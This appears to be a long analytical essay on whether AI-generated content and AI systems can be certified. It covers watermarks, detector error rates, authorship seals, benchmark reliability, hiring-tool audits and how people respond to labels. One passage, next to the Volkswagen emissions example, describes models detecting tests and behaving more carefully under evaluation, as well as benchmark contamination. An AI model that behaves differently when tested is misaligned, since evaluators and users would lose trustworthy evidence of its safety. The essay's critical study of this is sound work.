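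A watermark does not prove that AI wrote the text. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so its watermark can appear on work whose ideas came from someone else. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press release that people drafted and Claude only cleaned up. When Claude proofreads a text, the watermark is only in the corrections, so a lightly corrected letter may not trigger the detector. A long enough letter translated by Claude probably would, even though all its ideas came from a person.

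"Human-made" is therefore much harder to certify than "AI-made". One detector with one key may be enough to show that Claude produced a text, but showing that a person wrote it would require ruling out every AI system. Nemecek and colleagues report that no shared detector exists, so ruling out even the cooperative companies would mean asking each one separately. That would still leave open-source tools that people run on their own computers, and *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that schemes relying on the provider fail in those cases.

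Without the key, an outsider may not be able to tell whether a model marks its output. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find out by asking Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, to make the same kind of arbitrary word choice thousands of times. A published test for hidden preferences found none in ten set-ups. A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices that was absent in two models without a stated watermark. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

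### What platforms do with the evidence

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on platforms to look for the marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether platforms do this. On 21 September 2026 the researchers uploaded 17 realistic pictures and videos from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. A day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

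| Platform | Uploads labelled after a day |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

The numbers are small, and all the uploads came from new accounts on one day. The results still look better than those of an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise. In that test, YouTube labelled about half of the AI uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%.

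When the researchers then downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could find. Anyone who saved such a picture and shared it would usually be sharing a file without its record. California's ban on knowingly stripping records takes effect in January 2027.

Labels were scarcer on ordinary posts. The researchers examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 to be deepfakes under the EU's definition. Only 14 of those had a platform label. The judgement was partly subjective, and they counted only clear cases, so they probably missed the most skilful fakes. Five posts they had marked as genuine or unclear carried an AI label.

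### What a detector's verdict is worth

If a text has no mark, a checker can use a classifier, a program trained on texts by people and texts by AI models to tell them apart. The classifier gives each new text a score, and its builders choose the score above which it flags a text as AI-written. Lowering that threshold flags more AI texts but also wrongly flags more human ones.

How far to trust a detector's flag depends on how common AI texts are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-made, it flags 90 AI texts and 45 human ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it flags 9 AI texts and about 50 human ones, so more than four in five flags are wrong.

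How often detectors wrongly flag human writing depends on the detector and on what counts as a flag. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on academic texts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some flagged fewer than 1% of the texts, and others flagged nearly all. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely labeled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI". GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low confidence.

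The best detectors have become very good at recognising text that AI wrote from start to finish. Garina reported that in June 2026 the EU's Code of Practice still treated detection from style as not reliable enough. By December, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Pangram caught 97% of the fully AI texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the Gemini result does not depend on Pangram.

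That makes *Granta*'s use of Claude in May 2026 look less foolish. Readers had accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and *Granta*, which published the story, was widely ridiculed for investigating by asking Claude. The author was cleared and won the overall prize, but Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early in using Claude this way.

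Text that a person drafted and AI rewrote is much harder to detect. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. The company has since retired the version they tested, but similar failures are likely to recur, because detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained also failed abruptly when a new generation of models used different vocabulary.

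An institution could try to catch every AI-made text by running one detector for each model version and flagging any text that at least one detector identifies as AI-made. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated this with 23 detectors and found that it flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts. The table applies the error rates to the same 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-made.

| Detector and kind of AI text | AI texts caught | AI texts missed | Human texts wrongly flagged |
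|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| 23 detectors together, on rewritten abstracts (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 99 | 1 | 107 |
| Pangram, on abstracts rewritten by the model it found hardest (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 20 | 80 | Fewer than 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, on fully AI texts (Desai and colleagues) | 97 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

A flag from a cautious detector is now strong evidence that a text is AI-generated. A clean result is good evidence that AI did not write the whole text, but weak evidence that AI did not rewrite it.

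Rewritten text is hard to check partly because people disagree about what counts as AI writing. One of the collections that Desai and colleagues used includes human texts in which AI changed a median of only 2% of the words, and they count these as AI prose. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Some academic conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their reports but not to generate them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on this distinction, and all five flagged too many reviews that had followed the rule.

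Conferences still act on such verdicts. In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one group of submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 of them, more than 18%, without review. An author whose paper a detector wrongly flags has the same problem as the honest novelist.

A detector's advertised accuracy is a product claim, the kind that critics would rather certify, and it can also be false. Workado, an American company, sold a tool that it called "98 percent" accurate at telling AI text from human text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general writing, which is close to chance. According to the complaint, Workado had trained the tool to judge only academic texts. The agency approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado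 from advertising its detectors' accuracy without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to write to its customers about the settlement. Testers could check Workado's claim by running the tool on texts of known origin.

### Scientists who do not say

When scientific journals require researchers to disclose AI use but nobody checks, few do. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI as a writing aid, about one in a thousand. For every paper that disclosed, about 40 showed statistical signs of AI use. AI writing grew at a similar pace in journals with and without a policy on it.

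Estimates of this kind are more dependable than verdicts on single papers. If a word that chatbots favour suddenly becomes several times as common across a whole field, AI is probably responsible, even if nobody can say which authors used it. But detection errors can still distort the estimates. If a method mistook 1% of human papers for AI ones, it would wrongly suggest about ten cases of hidden AI use for each of the 76 papers that disclosed it, which would explain a quarter of the gap. The choice of detector also affects the estimate. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 10 of 500 that it had passed.

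Declarations have become more common since. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found them in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. Most came from the publisher Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, so the increase may reflect which authors are asked more than how many use AI. Computer scientists declare AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 40% of those at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

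Asking for disclosure therefore works better than the 2025 figures suggest, at least where admitting to AI use carries little shame. But the statements may not be accurate. An identical statement that AI had only improved the language appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. It may be true of some of them, but readers can't tell which.

### A signature for human work

Authors who want credit for using no AI have begun to put seals on their books. The best known is the "Human Authored" mark, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched for its members in January 2025 and opened to other authors in 2026. By March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had registered 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

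According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, applicants for the mark promise in a licence agreement that their text contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material. They may use AI to correct spelling or make an index, but not to rewrite whole sentences. The guild also considers it against the spirit of the mark to let AI develop the plot or characters, even if none of its words appear in the text.

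The guild does not inspect the books, saying it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text. It verifies authors' identities and gives each title a number that readers can look up in a public database. Non-members pay $10 a title. Authors who lie break the licence and infringe the guild's trademark, and may be liable for defrauding readers. The guild says that if it discovers misuse or readers report it, it will have shops take the books down and, if necessary, sue.

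Without inspection, the logo is not really a certification, although trademark law calls it a certification mark. It is more like an affidavit in which a farmer swears that he has not sprayed his field. Signing means worse consequences if a lie is discovered, but it does not make discovery more likely. Even yearly inspections did not stop Randy Constant from selling conventional grain as organic. The guild replies that publishing has always worked this way, since authors promise in their contracts that a book is original and publishers rely on that promise without checking it. That is a fair defence of the legal arrangement, but it is less reassuring to readers, because somebody may recognise the original of a plagiarised book, while a generated book has no original to recognise.

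One of the guild's safeguards is a crude check on whether a person could have written as many books as they register. An author may register at most ten titles a year without special permission, according to the Authors Guild. This limit would stop someone who generates a novel every day, but not someone who generates two a year.

The guild could now do more. It says it may buy detection software if it finds a reliable product, and at the false-flag rates that Desai and colleagues measured, screening all 5,000 titles would wrongly flag about one author at most. Screening would probably catch most novels that AI wrote outright. It would do much less to enforce the actual promise, which forbids having AI rewrite more than a trivial amount of text, because detectors are weakest at spotting AI rewriting.

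A model may be able to provide evidence that a person wrote a text. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 who wrote each of a set of unsigned stories, and it answered correctly for 92% of those by writers it said it knew well. A match with a known author's style would support her claim to have written a text, though an AI system imitating her might produce a match too. This method would not help a beginner, since the model identified none of the 91 stories by writers it did not know.

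A seal that does inspect the text may certify something weaker than fully human authorship. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes plans for Authortegrity, which would analyse each manuscript with AI software and then have a person review it. Authortegrity's definition of "human-authored" would include a book that is half human work.

### Marks that the law puts there

Genetic modification leaves altered DNA in a soybean, but writing with AI leaves only a style in the text, so Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to add a marker. "This text carries Claude's watermark" is a claim about the text itself, and somebody with the key can test it. The law has turned a fact about how something was made into a testable property of the thing, which the critics overlook in their second premise.

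The rule requiring AI systems to mark their output has made AI origin checkable only for systems whose makers comply, and only for content with enough room for a mark. It is most useful against careless users of the large commercial services, who include many students and advertisers. Somebody who wants to deceive has good reason to choose a system that adds no mark, so the content that worries lawmakers most is the least likely to have one.

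Testing also depends on who holds the key. Anyone can use a free tool to check a file for Claude's signed record, but Anthropic restricts its text detector to approved organisations, as the EU's code allows, and some business customers. Nemecek and colleagues object that the company will set the detector's threshold, decide who may use it and settle disputes about its results. A student who says the detector wrongly attributed her essay to Claude would have to appeal to the company that made it. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's assurance that the mark does not identify individual users, since a company could secretly give each customer a different key.

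Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish matched samples with and without a watermark and to disclose the watermark's settings. They also call for accredited auditors, a common test and detectors that work across companies. Some of this needs institutions that do not exist yet. However, researchers have already designed watermarks with a public key that anyone can use to verify the mark but not to forge it. If a company adopted one, readers could check for its mark without the company's permission.

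## Whether the performance and safety of a deployed AI system can be certified

A watermark can show which system wrote a text, but critics of process labels would rather certify how often a system gets things wrong. Their fourth premise is that testers can measure this error rate. Suppose a hospital wants software to translate its leaflets into Polish. A seller could offer a certificate stating, for example, that in October 2026 an independent tester drew 400 leaflets at random from those of twelve English hospitals, and version 3.1 made a serious error in 2 of them.

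The hospital needs every part of that sentence. The figure covers translation into Polish, so it is no guide to Urdu. It covers leaflets, and letters about individual patients may be harder to translate. It applies to version 3.1, which the seller may replace next month. It also depends on someone's judgement of which errors were serious. Two errors in 400 leaflets is a rate of 0.5%, but the true rate may be higher. Software that fails on 1.5% of leaflets would still make two or fewer errors in about 6% of such tests.

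### How many trials a claim needs

Software that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it fails on a share *p* of leaflets, the chance that it gets *n* random leaflets all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small failure rates, that chance drops to 5% when *pn* reaches about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

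| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time for an expert to judge them, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| Under 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years |

A single failure raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7 million trials for the last claim.

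Software can run three million trials quickly, but judging the results takes longer. Testers can use another model as the judge, but it makes mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used one model to grade nearly 59,000 answers and a second to check the answers that the first had marked as failures. The second model flagged 0.3% of all the answers as possibly misgraded. That error rate hardly matters for a system that fails several times in a hundred, but in three million trials it would produce about 9,000 false alarms, and a person would have to sort through them to find out whether any failure was real.

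The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, and rare failures often come from circumstances the tester did not think of. Real use supplies better trials much faster. A service with ten million uses a day reaches three million uses in about seven hours. But this makes its customers the test subjects, and somebody has to notice the failures.

The count starts again from zero with each new version. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone relying on a certificate for the old model would have been using the new one under the old name.

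### One system, several scores

Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 of these into families of four near-identical questions and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

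Both figures are accurate, but the first suits a person who asks once and the second a company that plans to run the same kind of job all day. An error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread. If each try had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get sixteen in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better because their mistakes fell repeatedly on the same questions. The top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time.

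A buyer can guard against random errors by asking a model twice, but this doesn't help with a question the model always gets wrong. Asking another company's model may not help either. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but had little trouble with the other three. A buyer who combines two systems that each fail 1% of the time therefore cannot assume that both will fail only once in 10,000 uses.

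Scores also depend on settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 35% chance of getting a whole family right at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its highest. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63%, but would have scored 67% if the researchers had not counted its refusals as failures. The writers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, so the questions are not a random sample of what people ask. The test is good for comparing models, but its scores are not estimates of the error rate in ordinary use.

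*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, that took questions people ask from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on some fact, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

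Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results through the ordinary website. Meta had raised the same objection two years earlier, when a spokesman complained in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, instead of Meta's public chatbot, which he said would mostly have sent voters to official sources.

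The objection is fair in principle, because a voter uses a model together with its instructions, search tool and filters, and a certificate for the model alone doesn't cover the rest. But a company can make this objection to almost any result it dislikes, so it would be better for testers to use the product as customers do.

Developers' own figures can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reported that two named versions of Claude searched the web on 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. The statement gives the task, the size of the test and the model versions, which is most of what a certificate needs. But the percentages measure how often Claude searched, not how often its answers were right.

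An average error rate over all uses would be no better, because it could hide frequent errors on one subject. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of American conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting. If Claude got a third of those wrong and everything else right, its overall error rate would be about 0.17%.

Other tests that autumn produced different results. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) put 400 prompts to each of six chatbots for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). ISD chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change, which should make outdated answers more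 likely. A voter in a state with settled rules would probably get better answers than such a test suggests.

### Passing the test without meeting the standard

The diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2015 passed the federal emissions test but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Their software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory, and then ran the pollution controls in full. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

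Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and driving them. One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. The researchers published the results in 2014 without knowing the cause. Californian and federal regulators kept questioning Volkswagen until it admitted the deception in September 2015.

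Volkswagen's car fraud lasted about as long as Randy Constant's fraud over how his grain was grown, even though Volkswagen's claim was about the product itself and was backed by a laboratory measurement and a government certificate. Volkswagen had made its cars run differently during testing. In both cases the evidence came from people outside the certification system.

Developers can inflate a score more simply by training a model, deliberately or by accident, on the questions and answers of a public test. In 2024 researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models' scores hardly dropped. Kelly and colleagues found a related weakness in 2026. In 8% of the wrong answers they examined, the model had solved the well-known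 version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

A company can also submit one version of a product for testing and release another. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators added the publicly released version, it ranked 32nd.

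Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaved more carefully whenever it detected a test would look safer in tests than it was in use, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars looked cleaner, even if nobody had programmed it to do so.

Secret questions are a partial remedy, so Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 private. But then only Google, which keeps the questions and also sells some of the ranked models, can rerun the whole test, so buyers and other outsiders have to trust its scores on the hidden questions. Nothing suggests bias, since OpenAI's models took the first two places. Anyone can check a public test, but the people whose systems it measures can also study it. Publishing the questions after each round would avoid both problems, but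 the tester would have to write a new test every time.

### New York's experiment with published results

New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools is the rule in force that comes closest to what the critics want. The impact ratio that employers must publish is easy to calculate, but it changes a lot in small samples. If a tool selects 10 of 25 men and 8 of 25 women, the ratio is 0.8, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.9. The rules also leave much to the auditor's discretion.

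*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor gets access to the algorithm. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data. Some auditors voluntarily check more than the ratio. The audit criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) cover governance and risk assessment as well as the statistics, so the certificate is partly about process.

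Few audit results appeared at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The city keeps no central register. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116.

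Nobody can tell how many of the employers that published no audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its use meets this test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding a bad result.

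Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse figure also has a good reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fine. When companies can choose to withhold results, the published ones are a poor guide to the rest.

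The state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

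The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 were already known to have published audits, so reviewing them could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to search for violators that nobody had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look beyond complaints. Since then it has gained money, staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the department's targets. Until it starts looking for employers that disclose nothing, their chance of detection in McCluskey's formula stays close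 to zero, so product claims need inspectors as much as process claims do.

### Where regulators control the process instead

Drug makers cannot test every tablet, because testing destroys it. The US Food and Drug Administration gives the example of testing 100 tablets from a batch of two million. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 clean tablets show only that less than about 3% of the batch is bad, which could still be almost 60,000 tablets. Since 1962, American law has therefore treated a drug as adulterated if the factory did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The rules cover things like cleaning, equipment, staff training and records.

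Manufacturers of sterile injections rely on their process to support a claim that testing the vials never could. They aim for a chance of no more than one in a million that a vial contains a living microbe. If 1% of a batch were contaminated, a test of twenty vials would miss it 82% of the time, so they measure how fast the steriliser kills microbes instead. Suppose two minutes of steam kill 90% of the most heat-resistant spores. Twelve minutes would reduce a million spores to about one, and another 12 would leave about a one-in-a-million chance that any survived. The manufacturer then has to show that every part of every load got the full 24 minutes at the right temperature, which instruments can record.

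Aviation has an even stricter target, which is that a failure that could destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this for a piece of software by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs running day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993. The software standard that regulators accept, DO-178C, instead sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. Their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For many of the objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

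DO-178C, a process standard for writing software correctly, does not yield a failure rate, and a program can meet it and still be dangerous. The flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, worked as its requirements specified, but those requirements let it push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. The process did not catch this mistake in the requirements.

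These examples make a good case for process rules where failures are rare and terrible, but they do not transfer easily to AI. The one-in-a-million figure for steam sterilisers is possible because people know how fast heat kills spores, whereas nobody has a comparable law for how much a given amount of safety training reduces rare failures. In ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line of code that meets a requirement, but an engineer cannot point to the numbers in a neural network that make a chatbot refuse to help a poisoner. Requiring developers to follow certain steps may well make AI systems safer, but the steps alone cannot establish a failure rate.

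Some process rules are worth having even without a certificate of the system's performance or safety. Suppose a new version of a service gets ten million uses a day and has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. If the company releases it to everyone, the fault will appear about 1,000 times on the first day. If it starts with 1% of users, the fault will appear about ten times, which is enough for an attentive company to notice. An inspector could check the release records to see whether the company had started with a small group.

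### What an auditor can confirm about an AI system

The second premise is that outsiders usually cannot check how a system was built. The public largely cannot check what companies disclose about training data, such as the summaries California requires. An auditor to whom the company gives access has more evidence to examine.

The auditor can do a kind of mass-balance check by comparing the licences with the logs of the training run. If a developer has licences for ten million pictures and the logs show a hundred million different ones, the rest came from somewhere else. As with organic grain, the check fails if the company keeps false records. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a safeguard in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, and the auditor reruns selected stretches with the declared data to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. Large omissions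 should show up as a mismatch, though a small amount of undeclared material might not.

Lawsuits can force an unwilling company to give the same access. In 2025 a federal judge in California found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, which a reader of a public summary could not have discovered. The judge relied on evidence that authors had obtained in their lawsuit against the company.

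Voluntary seals involve much less checking. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies generative AI models trained only on material that the developer owns or has suitably licensed, or that is in the public domain. According to Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, a company applies by describing in writing its data sources, its checks on suppliers and the records it keeps. Fairly Trained reviews this submission, may ask for more information, and reviews the certificate each year. The procedure includes no visit and no test of the model. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year, which together would buy at most a few days of an expert's time.

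This is closer to the Authors Guild's affidavit than to organic certification, which involves yearly visits, although a reviewer does read the submission and can reject it. A developer that lied consistently would probably pass. The seal also covers less than a buyer might think. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator might combine three models, often with different training data, and that companies can have just one model certified. A licence from a record label or stock library counts as consent, so an illustrator whose agency licensed her pictures in bulk may never have consented herself. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* acknowledges that creators disagree about whether this is enough.

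"We tested this model for dangerous behaviour before release" is also a process claim, and in some ways an easier one to audit. A developer can record a digital fingerprint of the model with each test, so an auditor can confirm that the developer tested the version it released and did so before the release date. The auditor can also rerun a sample of the tests and compare the results.

An auditor also needs the complete log of tests, including those the company did not publish. A developer that runs a test ten times and reports only the best run misleads people about the model, even if the reported result is accurate. The log can't settle whether the tests were the right ones. That is a matter of judgement, and the 737 MAX is a warning about how much can depend on it. But an auditor with enough access to check the old tests could also run new ones on questions the developer has never seen,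 and a hospital choosing translation software would learn more from the new tests.

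## How people respond to labels on AI-made content

A hospital's purchasing department may study a test report for an hour, but someone scrolling through social media looks at a label for a second or two. The critics' fifth premise is that people understand and use labels about results better than labels about process. The food studies could not settle this, but researchers have compared the two kinds of label directly on AI images.

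The process label in these experiments is usually "AI-generated". A *harm label* warns viewers that the content may mislead. It is the closest thing on social media to the product claims that critics prefer.

### Both kinds of label on the same fakes

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task meant to distract them, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

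In the first experiment, in October 2023, some participants saw no label and the rest saw one of four labels. "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who saw "AI-generated" believed the post about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label, and the average person who saw "Manipulated" believed it about as much as someone at the 39th.

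"Manipulated" is partly a process claim, because it describes what somebody did to the image, and it also implies wrongdoing, so this result supports harm labels less than it appears to. "False", which cited independent fact-checkers, was the plainest claim about truth. It lowered belief by 0.23, more than "AI-generated" did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment, in December 2023, separated process from harm by building each label from two parts. The process part was blank, "edited or digitally altered", or "generated using artificial intelligence". The harm part was blank or warned that the image "could mislead people". Combining them gives six conditions, including one with no label. The table shows how much each label lowered belief, in standard deviations. Wittenberg and colleagues report the figures for the combined labels, and the figures for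 the single labels follow from the averages they give for each part.

| | No warning | "Could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| **No statement about process** | Comparison group | −0.21 |
| **"Edited or digitally altered"** | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| **"Generated using artificial intelligence"** | −0.23 | −0.34 |

The statement about AI alone lowered belief about as much as the warning alone did. The two together lowered it most, though by less than the sum of their separate effects. The statement about AI also lowered the credibility of the image itself more, by 0.23 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.11 for the warning.

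Participants then rated "generated using artificial intelligence" as more helpful than "could mislead people" for learning how the content was made and, by 0.21 standard deviations, for judging whether it was true. The warning gives no reason for doubt, whereas learning that a picture of a news event, such as the fallen bridge, was made with AI removes the main reason to believe it. A definite verdict was more useful than a vague warning. In the first experiment, participants found "False" slightly more helpful than "AI-generated" for judging truth.

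Harm labels did better at discouraging sharing. "AI-generated" had no reliable effect on people's stated intention to share in either experiment, while the three other labels in the first experiment all reduced it. In the second experiment, most labels had effects on sharing too small to distinguish from chance. People sometimes share a picture they doubt because it is funny or concerns a subject they care about. Both experiments measured only stated intentions, and some participants said they had not noticed the label at first.

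Because every image in both experiments was misleading, a label that made people doubt everything would have scored as well as one that helped them tell true from false. Distinguishing these effects requires testing labels on true content too.

### What AI labels do to true content

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, took eight true and eight false news stories and had ChatGPT write a new headline for each from the full article. Nearly 2,000 Americans saw either the original headline or ChatGPT's version. Half rated the headlines' accuracy, and the others rated how likely they were to share them.

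The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points. The drop was similar for true headlines, false headlines, and human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. The label "False" lowered ratings of false headlines by 9.33 points. Participants therefore treated "AI-generated" as a mild sign of inaccuracy, not as a synonym for "false".

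Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, which removed almost all of that advantage.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, investigated why the label had this effect. Some participants were told that "AI-generated" meant a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. Others were told that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label lowered ratings only among people given the last definition or no definition. Readers who see an unexplained label seem to assume that no person was involved. Altay and Gilardi also cite a study in which listing the sources the AI used greatly reduced the loss of trust.

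Images add a complication, because a genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and another saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Participants said whether they believed each post. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

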